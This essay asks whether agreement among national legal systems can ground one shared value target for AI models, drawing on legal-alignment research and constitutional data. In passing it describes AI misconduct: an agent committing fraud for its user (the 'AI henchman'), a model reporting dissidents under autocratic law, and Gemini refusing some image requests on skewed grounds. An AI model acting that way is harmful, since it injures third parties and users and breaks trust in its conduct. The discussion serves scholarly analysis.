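# Does agreement among the world's legal systems justify giving AI models one shared set of values?

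## What does it mean to give an AI model a shared value target?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer questions, write documents and carry out tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and people in almost every country use them. Those companies decide how the models behave, including which requests they help with, how they handle facts about private people, and what tone they take about religion or politics. A *value target* is the standard of conduct that a developer trains a model to meet. The target is shared if the developer holds the model to the same standard for users everywhere.

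Differences between laws complicate this. A *jurisdiction* is a territory with its own law, usually a country but sometimes a state or the European Union. The same facts can lead to different legal results in different jurisdictions. *CrossLex* (2026) tests whether language models can distinguish these results. It uses the case of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership, a contract whose legal effect may depend on where the buyer lives.

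A developer meets the same difficulty in requests that a user could type anywhere in the world. Here are three:

- "Has my neighbour ever been convicted of a crime?"
- "Write a flyer mocking the king."
- "Undress the woman in this photo."

For each of them, the model will either do what the user asked or produce a *refusal*, meaning any failure to do it, whether the model declines openly or evades. The developer has no neutral setting to choose, because even a model whose developer never thought about the flyer will either write it or not.

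One proposal is to draw the shared values from law. Legal systems sometimes become more alike, a process known as *legal convergence*. Where many of them have come to share a norm, a developer could train a global model to follow it. How much this would settle depends partly on how developers shape a model's conduct.

### How a developer sets a model's conduct

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the points at which a developer can act. The earliest is pre-training, when the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. The collection includes a great deal of law (court decisions, statutes, treatises), along with novels, forum arguments and much else. The model learns what people in many places consider proper, but pre-training doesn't specify whose views it should follow.

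Post-training steers a model towards the conduct its developer wants. The developer describes that conduct in a document and trains the model to follow it. Two prominent examples are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models. Anthropic uses Claude to draft training material from the constitution: texts that help a model learn what the document contains, conversations in which it might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. Later versions of Claude can be trained on this material. If a developer wanted its model to write satire about rulers, it would say so in the document, and a funny flyer about a monarch would rank above a lecture on respect for the crown.

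Other means act while the model is in use. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Companies widely use such prompts to fit one trained model to particular uses, according to *Reflect* (2026), a proposal for steering models without retraining them. Filters are separate programs that check the request before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does, and block what they classify as forbidden. A model's tools also affect what it can answer. A model with no search tool can only answer the question about the neighbour from what it absorbed in training, whereas a model with access to court records can search them. *Geoblocking* switches off a function or an output for users in certain places, so an image editor, for instance, may be unavailable there.

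None of this guarantees that the model will behave as the developer specified. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a target and gives several reasons why OpenAI's models miss it. Training may lag behind the latest text, which OpenAI usually writes zero to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it cannot cover every situation that users will create. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new setting. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. To "train a model to a norm" therefore means to make some conduct much more likely, and a developer that needs more certainty has to add filters or other controls.

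### What can differ from country to country

Training adjusts a model's weights, the set of numbers that determine what it writes. Everyone who uses the same model uses the same weights, so the effects of pre-training and post-training apply in every country. System prompts, filters, tools and geoblocks are separate from the weights, and a company can change them for one country without changing them for others.

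Where the line falls depends partly on cost. A developer could train a separate copy of the model for each country, but Kolt and colleagues point out that changes to pre-training, and to some kinds of post-training, may cost substantially more than changes to prompts or filters. People outside the company usually have no access to the training of a leading commercial model, so a government that wants different conduct from such a model has to persuade the company or rely on prompts and filters.

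There may also be a technical reason for caution about writing local rules into shared weights. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) report in *Claude's Constitution* that training Claude to show even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. If Claude followed the rule even when it did the person no good, it might learn that protecting itself comes before meeting that person's needs. This is Anthropic's working understanding of its own models, and the document gives no measurements to support it. If this is right, a rule added for one country could change answers in others, and a bad universal norm could do damage well outside its own subject.

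But a shared target doesn't have to produce identical conduct. "Obey the traffic law of the place you are in" is a single rule, and it puts drivers on the left in Japan and on the right in France. A developer could likewise train a model to follow the law of the relevant jurisdiction, but the model would then need to know which jurisdiction that is. Kolt and colleagues list the candidates: where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer, the deploying company or the user is based, and where the people affected by the model's action are. For the photo, these could easily be four different countries, and location data from the user's device would identify only one.

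OpenAI's *Model Spec* shows how a company can combine fixed and variable rules. It ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, most of them prohibitions, apply in every conversation. System-level rules rank second, and OpenAI can vary them by product or by user characteristics such as age. Instructions from outside developers who build on the model rank third, users' instructions fourth, and guidelines, which context alone can override, last. *Localization* is the adaptation of a model's language, content or conduct to one country. In OpenAI's own consumer products, it may override only the guidelines, with one exception for "legal compliance".

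The exception lets local law change a model's conduct more than local taste can. Under OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. Where the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI also sets red lines for all deployments, including a ban on using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. The wording about legal compliance dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenage users and the handling of false premises, and mention no change to localization.

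### Three designs

A developer can use these methods to pursue any of three designs. Under one global standard, the developer trains a model to behave the same way in every country. Under local versions, each country gets a model, or a set of controls around one, that fits its own law and customs. Under a *common minimum* with local variation, the model follows a small set of rules everywhere, and the rest of its behavior can vary from place to place.

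Real products are rarely pure cases. Claude's constitution is close to a global standard because one document governs all of Anthropic's mainline models, but Askell and colleagues leave room for narrower company guidelines that take account of legal constraints, among other things. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would suit the country's dialect, culture and law. OpenAI had stated three days earlier that its red lines apply to every deployment. If it keeps to that, the Emirati product is a common minimum with a good deal of variation on top, rather than a purely local version.

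Researchers have begun to build tests for local targets too. *ABench* (2026) scores models against the regulatory and cultural expectations of one region, and its ethics statement disclaims any attempt to define universal moral truth. A model could score high on this test and low on one written for another region.

### The argument from legal agreement

The case for taking a shared target from the law can be put in four steps, where N stands for any norm, such as a rule against opening other people's letters:

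1. Many legal systems contain N.
2. Their agreement shows either that N is right or that people with different values can accept it.
3. A norm of that kind may be trained into a model that people use everywhere.
4. So developers should train the model to N.

Step 2 joins two claims that need different evidence. Call them the truth reading and the acceptance reading.

On the truth reading, agreement among legal systems is some evidence of what is right, much as agreement among witnesses is some evidence of what happened. If a hundred countries forbid opening other people's letters, that is some reason to think it is wrong. The evidence is much weaker if they all took the rule from a single colonial code than if they arrived at it separately. Its strength also depends on whether the lawmakers were in a good position to judge, and whether they were trying to find out what was right or had some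 other purpose, such as pleasing a trading partner.

On the acceptance reading, nobody has to show that N is true, and a copied rule may do as well as a home-grown one if people have since come to accept it as their own. The evidence has to come from the people who live under the rule. It should show, for example, whether a devout Catholic and a secular liberal each find grounds in their own outlook for not opening other people's letters, and whether they would still support the rule if they had the power to drop it. The demanding version of this is John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different moral outlooks endorse the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. Statutes are weak evidence of such a consensus, since a government can enact laws that most of its people dislike.

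Establishing the argument on one reading doesn't establish it on the other, because a norm can be correct but widely resented, or mistaken but agreeable to everyone. Showing that societies all over the world invented N independently doesn't show that people accept it, and even very favourable opinion surveys don't show that it is right.

The developers' own documents lean toward acceptance as the target, though not wholly. Askell and colleagues explain that by "good values" they do not mean a fixed set of correct ones. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the constitution's stated hope for ethical conduct that "many humans across ethical traditions would recognize" as sensible. The constitution also calls for Claude to be genuinely ethical, which is a stronger requirement than acting in ways people would recognize as sensible. OpenAI reasons that because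 many matters have no single moral answer everyone can agree on, a company should publish its rules where people can argue with them. Both companies are looking for something that people who disagree could live with. Neither is counting legal systems here, but legal agreement might be a way to find it.

The argument depends on the other steps more than it seems to. Step 1 depends heavily on how broadly one describes N. Many constitutions could contain the words "respect for private life" without settling what a model should answer about the neighbour. A description of N broad enough for every country to share may be too vague to train toward, while fewer countries may share one narrow enough to settle a case.

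Step 3 takes a norm that lawmakers wrote for people and institutions and applies it to software. This is easy enough for a rule about letters. Kolt and colleagues suggest, as one approach, designing AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to them if they were human actors. But some norms bind only governments, such as the rule that a state may not try a person twice for the same offence. Even if every legal system contained that rule, it would be harder to see what a chatbot should do with it.

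The argument also moves from "may" in step 3 to "should" in step 4, but a norm can be an acceptable target without being the best one available. The argument needs a further premise, that N has a better claim to be the target than whatever the company's staff would have written. Supporters of *legal alignment*, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods, argue that law made through legitimate public institutions has an authority that a private company's policy lacks.

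## Why would anyone take an AI's values from the law?

Supporters of legal alignment complain that when a company writes the rules for a model used across the world, a few employees decide questions on which everyone else disagrees. Nay (2023) made an early version of this complaint in *Law Informs Code*, which dates back to 2022. Scholars and companies were proposing to build "ethics" into AI, but it was unclear whose ethics it would be or who would get a say. Nay thought developers should align AI with democratically endorsed law instead. Developers could also survey opinion or pay people to label situations as ethical or unethical, but neither method has an authoritative way to turn conflicting views into one decision. A legislature does this every time it passes a statute, and a court can then settle what the statute means.

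Older proposals for law-abiding computers had programmers translate a few legal rules into code by hand. Language models made that unnecessary because they can work from the text of the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer for someone, such as moving money or sending messages. An agent loyal only to its user would commit fraud whenever fraud was profitable and nobody was likely to notice. O'Keefe and colleagues call such a system an "AI henchman". They want the law to place duties directly on agents and to require agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to refuse illegal orders.

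Kolt and colleagues' survey of the field covers a wider range of uses. Developers can train a model to interpret vague instructions with a lawyer's methods. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares a model to a judge who must extend old cases to a new one. Developers can also borrow legal structures, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) describes law in this role as a coach rather than an umpire. But a developer could train a model to read instructions as a careful judge would and still write all the instructions itself. To take the model's values from law, the developer has to use the content of legal rules.

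### Why law rather than company rules

Suppose a user asks a model to find out who runs an anonymous social media account, and the model's instructions say only "respect privacy". Kolt and colleagues use this example to show how little guidance a short principle gives. The law is likely to give more, because courts have ruled on disputes between people who wanted a name and people who wanted to keep it secret, and each judgment makes the rule a little more specific. Judges have to give reasons, which the losing side can attack on appeal. If the public dislikes the result, the legislature can change the rule, and a model that follows current law should then change too, provided its developer keeps its legal sources up to date. The public also has some part in making the rules, since people elect legislators, comment on draft regulations and sit on juries.

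Companies could close some of this gap on their own, though they can't give themselves a public mandate. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the developers' documents are getting longer and more detailed, and a company could also publish its reasons or a collection of decided cases.

*Law-Following AI* uses Google's Gemini image generator to illustrate the trouble caused when a company picks its AI's values. In early 2024, Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and it refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Many people concluded that the product reflected the politics of Google's staff. O'Keefe and colleagues think such complaints are inevitable in a society with many factions, because any values a company picks will look like those of one faction. They claim that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values,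 though they don't claim it is morally perfect.

Law also has practical advantages as a source of values. More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the idea, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these advantages. Lawyers broadly agree that the law is found in constitutions, statutes and court decisions. Legal prohibitions tend to be clearer than moral ones. Courts can also settle disagreements about what a law means, whereas nobody has that authority over ethics.

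If all this is right, the argument from legal agreement has the premise it lacked, that law has a better claim than company policy to set an AI's values. But the reasons don't all apply equally well across countries. Even an autocracy can have detailed statutes, a long record of decided cases and a final court of appeal, but a democratic mandate comes from a particular public. Brazil's voters can authorize a rule for Brazil, but this gives nobody in Kenya a reason to accept it. So the strongest reason for preferring law to company policy supports using each country's own law for its own people, rather than one set of values for everyone.

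### What law leaves to the developer

Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", meaning it is necessary but not sufficient for a safe and ethical system. Plenty of bad conduct is legal. Someone who repeats a friend's secret at a party has usually broken no law, and a model could encourage a lonely user to talk to it all day without breaking one either. Developers who care about their users' long-term well-being need guidance from outside the law.

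For a chatbot, the gap may be wider than the phrase "lower bound" suggests, because most legal rules forbid things and relatively few require anyone to help a stranger. The American constitution protects a person who writes a flyer mocking the king, but no American law obliges anybody to write one for someone else. A model could therefore comply with American law whether it wrote the flyer or refused. The developer still has to choose, and that choice depends on the staff's own views, which the law was supposed to replace. This will happen more often in countries that leave their citizens more freedom.

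The law can also be too strict. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in a medical emergency. Many legal systems excuse some such violations, and some illegal acts, such as civil disobedience, may even be admirable. Legislators also write rules expecting officials to enforce them only some of the time. The workshop's proceedings mention research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, across the internet. Rules that officials rarely enforce could start to have effects the legislators never intended.

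Supporters of taking an AI's values from the law don't want a model to obey every law. An early forum post on the idea, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, rejected that aim as both hard and unnecessary. *Law-Following AI* ranks the prohibition of murder far above the rules on jaywalking, but leaves open the full list of laws a model should obey. Whoever draws up that list will have a good deal of influence over the model's values.

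These arguments are about law in democracies. Nay writes of "democratically endorsed" law, O'Keefe and colleagues of what holds "in a republic", and Kolt and colleagues restrict their claim to democratic societies under the rule of law. Even there, law represents people imperfectly. Nay admits that it partly reflects who has held political power. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment*, a May 2026 interview in The Regulatory Review, Boeglin concedes that lawmaking too often fails to represent everyone it affects, but still prefers it to the present arrangement, in which alignment mostly reflects the personal views of people who work at AI companies.

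Many jurisdictions have no democratic procedure to appeal to. A model that rigorously followed the law there might report dissidents to the police or refuse to help them organize. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn that although law-following AI supports the rule of law in a republic, in an autocracy it "may promote rule by law", where rulers use law to control others without being bound by it.

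A developer's reason for valuing law affects how it should count legal systems. Suppose a hundred countries have the same rule, but forty of them are autocracies. Someone who values law for its democratic origin should give those forty much less weight, even though their statutes have the same wording as the rest. Someone who values law as evidence of what is right might still give them some weight, if their lawmakers had been trying to work that out.

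### Whose law applies?

A developer that takes a model's values from the law still has to decide which country's law the model should follow in a given conversation. Courts face a similar question when a dispute involves several countries, and they answer it with rules known as conflict of laws. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers start from those rules.

Which country's law an AI follows can matter a great deal. In a hypothetical case, a Thai student in Boston uses an AI agent to write a flyer mocking the king of Thailand and order five hundred copies from a print shop in Bangkok. A Californian company trained the model, a Bangkok firm runs the app the student uses, and a data centre in Oregon handles the request. Thai law punishes insults to the king with three to fifteen years in prison, while American law permits them.

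| Whose law the model follows | Country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's location | United States | The model may write the flyer and order the copies |
| The developer's | United States | The same |
| The server's | United States | The same, until the company moves the work to another country |
| The deploying company's | Thailand | The model refuses |
| The place where the agent acts | Thailand, for the printing | The model refuses at least to order the copies |
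| The people affected | Thailand | The model refuses |

None of these options is obviously right. The user's location will often be the natural choice, but it doesn't always fit the argument from democratic mandate, since the student has no vote in the United States but would have one in Thailand. The developer's location would give one answer for every user in the world, but only by exporting the law of the developer's country, so that Californians would set the terms for Thais, Kenyans and everyone else. The server's location is close to arbitrary, since a company can move its computing to another country for reasons unrelated to the flyer.

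Going by the place of action makes more sense for an agent that does things than for a chatbot that only produces text. It may also split the request, so that the agent writes the flyer for a reader in Boston but declines to order the printing in Bangkok. Going by the people affected leads to a similar result. They include the king, but also the print shop's staff, who would risk arrest without having agreed to it. A model might have good reason to protect the staff even if its developer thought the Thai law was bad. But it can be hard to identify who is affected. If the student posted the flyer online, the people affected could be anywhere.

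Kolt and colleagues suggest that legislators, courts, developers or users could choose among these options, but do not say which of them should. Technology does not settle the choice either. A model could work from live location data, from what it knows about the user and the deploying company, or from a contract that specifies the governing law, and then look up the current local rule in a database. For the student, the location data would point to Massachusetts, while the app's terms of service might well point to Thailand.

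### What should a model do with an unjust law?

Half the rows in the table end in a refusal, and many people would say the Thai law doesn't deserve to be followed. Kolt and colleagues think a well-aligned system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it through elections. If the model obeys, it may entrench the injustice on a large scale. If it chooses which laws to follow, it weakens the principle that the same law applies to everyone and takes on a power that no public gave it.

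Boeglin's answer is to accept variation between countries and let developers opt out of the worst cases. He told The Regulatory Review that legal alignment "naturally incorporates the diversity of value systems around the world", which he counts as a strength. Many rival approaches would have a model behave the same way everywhere, even where people's expectations differ dramatically. A developer might reasonably decline to align its model to the laws of a legal system whose values it would be very reluctant to endorse. Boeglin compares this to the way technology companies already keep their products out of certain countries for fear of misuse.

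The comparison is limited because a company that stays out of a country doesn't have to decide how its model should behave there. A company that offers its model while ignoring local law needs some other standard, most likely its own. Its staff would also decide which countries' laws deserve respect. This brings back some of the private discretion that Boeglin objects to. The approach may still be an improvement, since rejecting a handful of legal systems involves far less discretion than writing every rule from scratch.

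The other answer is to put international human rights law above national law. Kolt and colleagues offer this as one potential response to unjust laws, citing Prabhakaran and colleagues (2022), Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), Samway and colleagues (2025), and Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025). Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal concerns "negative" rights, or rights against interference, such as the right not to be tortured. The approach is appealing because a developer could reject an oppressive statute by pointing to commitments that states have made, without relying on its own moral opinions. Anthropic's original 2023 constitution for Claude included some principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others based on Apple's terms of service. According to Kolt and colleagues, the revised constitution no longer incorporates legal texts like these.

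Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, describe how an agent might apply a treaty. The agent follows its user's instructions unless they would breach a treaty designated in advance. Before acting, it reasons in writing about whether its plan raises a treaty issue, then decides whether the plan is lawful. They present this as a way for states to make commitments to one another about advanced AI. It would address unjust national laws only if the designated treaty were a human rights treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the scheme fits badly with the probabilistic nature of language models. The same check might approve a plan on one run and block it on the next. This would also be a problem for a model that followed national law.

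Human rights law also has problems as a target. It mainly binds states, and Kolt and colleagues warn that its concepts don't transfer easily to AI systems. Its terms are broad, so someone would have to decide whether Thailand's penalty is a permissible limit on free expression before deciding whether the model should write the student's flyer. Unelected governments can accept treaties too, so the democratic argument for preferring law to company policy doesn't explain why a treaty should override a statute passed by an elected parliament. A supporter of human rights law can say that some rights should be beyond the reach of any majority. This may well be true, but it is a moral claim about which law should prevail, and it needs a defence that doesn't rest on how the law was made.

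So a developer could accept the whole case for legal alignment and still not know whether to align its models to one target or many. If the developer follows Boeglin, its model may write the flyer under American law and refuse under Thai law. If the developer puts human rights first, the model should give the same answer under both. The developer could also have the model follow local law within the limits set by human rights, but it would then have to say where those limits are.

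The choice of jurisdiction matters only where the laws differ. If Thailand, the United States and the human rights treaties all had the same rule about the flyer, a developer wouldn't have to choose. Legal agreement would then be useful even to a developer who doubted that it proved anything about right and wrong. But the laws would have to agree on what to do about the flyer, not just on a general phrase such as "freedom of expression".

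## How can we tell whether laws have converged, and why do they?

Legal systems can agree in the wording of their laws, in the results their courts reach, or in what officials and citizens do. Systems that agree in one of these ways often differ in another, so anyone who claims that many legal systems contain some norm needs to say which kind of agreement they have found.

Law and Versteeg (2011) point out in *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism* that the constitutions of Luxembourg and North Korea both promise a right to work, rest for workers, free compulsory schooling and protection for private property. These shared promises do not show that the two governments treat people alike.

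Torture shows the same gap on a larger scale. In *Getting to Rights*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons (2013) found explicit bans on torture in 187 of the 552 constitutions adopted before 1984, the year of the UN Convention against Torture, and in 137 of the 166 adopted afterwards. In *The failure of constitutional torture prohibitions*, Chilton and Versteeg found no evidence that these bans reduce torture. They acknowledge that the data may be too poor to show an effect, or that the bans may need more time.

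The same constitutional right can also lead to different results in court. A family whose daughter has no school place might win a court order in one country but have no case in another. Jung (2014), in *Economic and Social Rights in National Constitutions*, examined sixteen such rights in 195 constitutions and found a right to education in nearly all of them. But only about a third of countries let people go to court over all the social rights in their constitutions. Another third make some enforceable and treat the others as aspirations, and the rest treat them all as aspirations or include hardly any.

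Courts can also reach the same result under differently worded constitutions. In the United States, Denmark and Singapore, judges can strike down statutes although the constitution doesn't expressly give them that power. Law and Versteeg found that 82 per cent of constitutions expressly gave courts this power in 2006. When they added countries where courts strike down statutes without such a clause, the figure rose to about 87 per cent.

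For training a model, results usually matter most. A developer deciding about the flyer that mocks the king needs to know what would happen to the person who printed it, and can't learn that from a constitutional promise of free expression alone. The developer can start with court decisions, but where officials ignore the courts or nobody dares to sue, the developer has to look at what officials do in practice.

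### Comparing results instead of words

The best-known method for comparing results is the functional method, which comes from *An Introduction to Comparative Law*, a textbook from around 1970 by the German scholars Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz. The researcher starts from a practical problem and describes it without using any country's legal terms, then looks in each legal system for whatever deals with that problem and compares the outcomes. The method is called functional because it compares rules by what they do in practice.

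Suppose an uncle promises over dinner to give his nephew a car and then changes his mind. English law won't hold him to it, because the nephew gave nothing in return and the uncle signed no deed. German law won't either, because a promise of a gift must be notarized. A researcher who searched the German civil code for the English doctrine of "consideration" wouldn't find it and might wrongly conclude that German law enforces casual promises.

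Zweigert and Kötz add a working presumption that developed legal systems reach similar practical results. A researcher who finds nothing in the obvious chapter of a foreign code should therefore keep looking. One who still finds a large difference at the end should go back and ask whether the original question was too narrow, or whether some other part of the foreign system handles the problem.

Critics object that this method is biased toward finding similarity because it starts by assuming it. Researchers who recheck only the differences they find will correct the false ones but leave false similarities in place. They can also nearly always describe a problem broadly enough for the solutions to match. For example, Thailand's law against insulting the king and American defamation law both protect reputations, so the two countries agree on that description even though they disagree about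 the flyer.

A defender can reply that the presumption is only a rule of thumb, which evidence can overturn, and that the opposite habit of judging foreign law by its wording also produces errors. This seems right for the uncle's car. But Zweigert and Kötz themselves exempted areas where strong moral or political views shape the law, notably family law. Mockery of kings, the exposure of a neighbour's past and sexual images of real people all seem to fall into such areas. A developer therefore can't rely on the presumption for the requests where it most needs help, and would have to establish agreement case by case.

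### Does a copied rule stay the same rule?

Legal systems often have similarly worded laws because one copied the other. Scholars call the copied rule a *legal transplant*, and they disagree about how much of it stays the same in the new system.

The Scottish legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that law usually changes through borrowing. His best evidence is Roman law. Jurists in a slaveholding empire worked out rules on sale, loans and ownership that later passed into the codes of France and Germany, and from there to much of the world. Turkey adopted most of the Swiss civil code in 1926, although the two societies were very different. These cases show that rules can work outside the society that produced them. Watson concluded that private law depends less on a society's needs than people suppose, and more on the habits of lawyers, who borrow from systems they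 admire and whose books they can read.

Pierre Legrand argued in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) that a rule consists of its words and the meaning readers give them. Judges read a text in the light of their training, their idea of a judge's role, and local history. When legislators copy the words of a foreign rule, their own judges give those words a new meaning, so the country ends up with a different rule.

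The phrase "good faith" is strong evidence for Legrand's view. A 1993 European directive required courts in every member state to use it when judging the small print of consumer contracts. German judges had relied on good faith for decades to adjust many kinds of contracts, while English contract law recognized no general duty of good faith. Gunther Teubner argued in 1998 that putting the phrase into English law would create new differences between the two countries instead of removing the old ones.

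Watson mostly tracked texts and Legrand asked what they mean, so both can be right about much of this. But Legrand's "impossible" is too strong. A rule that creditors must sue within three years will work much the same in two very different cultures because it leaves a judge little to interpret, whereas "good faith" leaves nearly everything to the judge. So a shared text is better evidence of a shared rule when the text is precise, but the phrases that most countries share, such as "freedom of expression", seldom are.

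### Counting constitutional rights

Most of the statistical work on convergence compares the text of laws, usually constitutions. Law and Versteeg read all 729 constitutions in force in 188 countries between 1946 and 2006. They recorded whether each one contained each of sixty provisions, nearly all of them rights.

The world's constitutions share a large core of rights. By 2006, freedom of religion, freedom of expression, private property and equality each appeared in 97 per cent of them, and some protection of privacy in 95 per cent. The share that included women's rights rose from 35 per cent in 1946 to 91 per cent in 2006. Over the same period, the number of rights in the average constitution rose from 19 to 33, out of the 56 substantive rights on the list.

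These figures depend on how the researchers coded the texts. They merged related rights, so a constitution counts as protecting privacy if it covers any one of several things, such as the home, letters or personal data. They left out how courts had interpreted the texts. They also left out clauses that let the government limit a right, except for the right to property. A constitution that protects speech except where a statute forbids it therefore scores the same as one without the exception, even though the exception would decide a case like the flyer.

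Elkins and colleagues used a list of 74 rights and found less agreement. Only a few classic liberties came close to universal, and the vast majority of the rights appeared in fewer than half of contemporary constitutions. In Law and Versteeg's data, 35 of the 60 provisions appeared in at least half. The two projects used different samples, but part of the gap probably comes from the lists, because when a researcher divides rights more finely, most countries share fewer of them.

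Law and Versteeg also found that constitutions were becoming less alike in some respects. They measured the similarity of every pair with a correlation that runs from −1, when two constitutions differ on every provision, to 1, when they match on all of them. The average fell slightly, from 0.377 in 1946 to 0.352 in 2006.

That fall is weaker evidence of divergence than it looks, because the correlation discounts any agreement that two long lists of rights would produce by chance. For example, two constitutions that each contain 54 of the sixty provisions but leave out a different six agree on 48 provisions, or 80 per cent, yet their correlation is about −0.11. As constitutions around the world add rights, the average correlation can fall even while most pairs share more rights.

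The better evidence of division comes from which rights tend to appear together in a constitution. Two traits account for 90 per cent of the variation in Law and Versteeg's data: the number of rights a constitution contains and its position on a scale that they call ideological. At the libertarian end, constitutions mainly protect people from the state, through rights such as the one against self-incrimination. At the statist end, they give the state wide duties to provide for people and often give citizens duties as well. Former British colonies cluster at the libertarian end, while the statist end includes North Korea and China but also Germany and Italy. In 1946 more than 40 per cent of constitutions were near the middle of the scale, and by 2006 only about 20 per cent were. Within each camp, constitutions were becoming more alike.

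This evidence supports basing a shared value target on a short list of rights that nearly every state has put in writing, but not the idea that states are moving towards one complete set. The figures stop in 2006. A newer collection, WORLD Policy Analysis Center's *Constitutions Data Download*, covers all 193 UN members as of June 2024, but it focuses mainly on equality and social rights, and it too records what constitutions promise.

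### Promises and practice

In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), Law and Versteeg measured how well countries respect the rights their constitutions promise. According to *The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023), they checked which of fifteen rights each constitution promised, gave the country up to one point for respecting each promised right, and divided the total by the number of rights promised. A country that promises ten rights, fully respects four and ignores the rest scores 0.4.

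A country can therefore rank well by promising little. *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012), an I-CONnect blog post by a co-author of the study, ranks Sudan worst, followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda is not among the worst twenty-five, although a local law lecturer had just called its constitution a farce.

Practice is much harder to measure than text. Law and Versteeg had to combine five sources, and used literacy rates to judge whether a state was keeping its promise of education. Gutmann and colleagues built a more uniform measure by matching fourteen constitutional rules with expert ratings of what governments did in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. Compliance rose over the period, mostly around 1990, and it correlates far more closely with democracy than with wealth. They also warn against an older index that asks experts for one overall verdict on whether a government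 respects its constitution, and that ranks China above the United States.

Gutmann and colleagues' data allow a rough test of the dispute over legal transplants. If copied law works less well in its new country, governments should comply less with constitutions that openly name a foreign model. They found no statistically significant difference. But such constitutions make up only 2 per cent of the data, and the best estimate was that compliance with them is almost a full standard deviation lower. With so few cases, the result is weak evidence for either side. Even full compliance wouldn't refute Legrand, because a government can faithfully follow a borrowed clause that its judges read in a new way.

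Researchers also disagree about whether writing down more rights helps. Elkins and colleagues conclude that human rights treaties, and constitutions that repeat their contents, have improved practice. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue that long lists do harm, because a government can excuse violating one right by invoking another. They compared 96 newly adopted constitutions and found that, after adoption, countries in the quarter with the most constitutional rights had human rights scores about a third of a standard deviation lower than the others. They also found that Vladimir Putin's government in Russia used the constitution's promises of human dignity, religious freedom and protection for children to justify restrictions on speech.

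Chilton and Versteeg concede that they cannot prove the long lists caused the decline. Gutmann and colleagues found no sign that constitutions with more promises fare worse, though they counted only fourteen basic rules, compared with Chilton and Versteeg's 102 rights. Whichever study is right, the text of a constitution is a poor guide to how a government behaves, so a developer who wants to know what people in a country can rely on will have to check separately.

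### Why laws become alike

*The diffusion of constitutional rights* (Goderis and Versteeg, 2014) names four ways a right can spread: coercion, competition, learning and acculturation (roughly, imitation).

Coercion includes conquest and empire. Britain gave many of its colonies a bill of rights at independence, modelled on the European Convention on Human Rights. The United States occupied Japan after the Second World War, and people often describe the Japanese constitution as imposed. David Law (2013), in *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, disputes that label, noting that the document was still in force more than six decades after the occupation ended. A rule that begins under pressure can later gain real support, or survive because nobody can agree on a replacement.

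Laws converge partly because states compete for money and people. David Law has suggested that skilled workers prefer countries that protect civil liberties, so governments that want such workers have a reason to offer rights. States also learn from each other. Drafters look at what other countries have tried and copy what seems to have worked. A country that borrows a widely used rule can also use the court decisions that explain it.

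In imitation, unlike learning, drafters adopt a right without checking whether it works, because respectable states are expected to have it. Some do so to gain acceptance. Law and Versteeg mention Taiwan, which has regular diplomatic relations with few countries and made constitutional reforms it knew powerful states would approve of.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948, probably served as a template for this kind of borrowing. Elkins and colleagues found that the nine constitutions written in 1947 averaged 17.6 rights, and the six written in 1949 averaged 31. The Declaration included a right to the free development of one's personality, which was in no constitution in force in 1948 but appeared in 22 per cent of later ones. Inclusion in the Declaration made a right about 50 per cent more common in later constitutions, after allowing for its age and earlier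 popularity. Some of that increase may have happened anyway, because the rights in the Declaration were already spreading faster than others before 1948.

The great powers don't seem to have dictated the Declaration's list of rights. Of the constitutions then in force, Haiti's and Iceland's matched it best, and the American one was in the bottom fifth. It is less clear whether binding treaties add anything. Elkins and colleagues find that states which ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later write more of its rights into their constitutions. But in *Law versus Norms*, Versteeg tracked 103 rights in 188 countries over 61 years and found that human rights treaties had only a limited effect.

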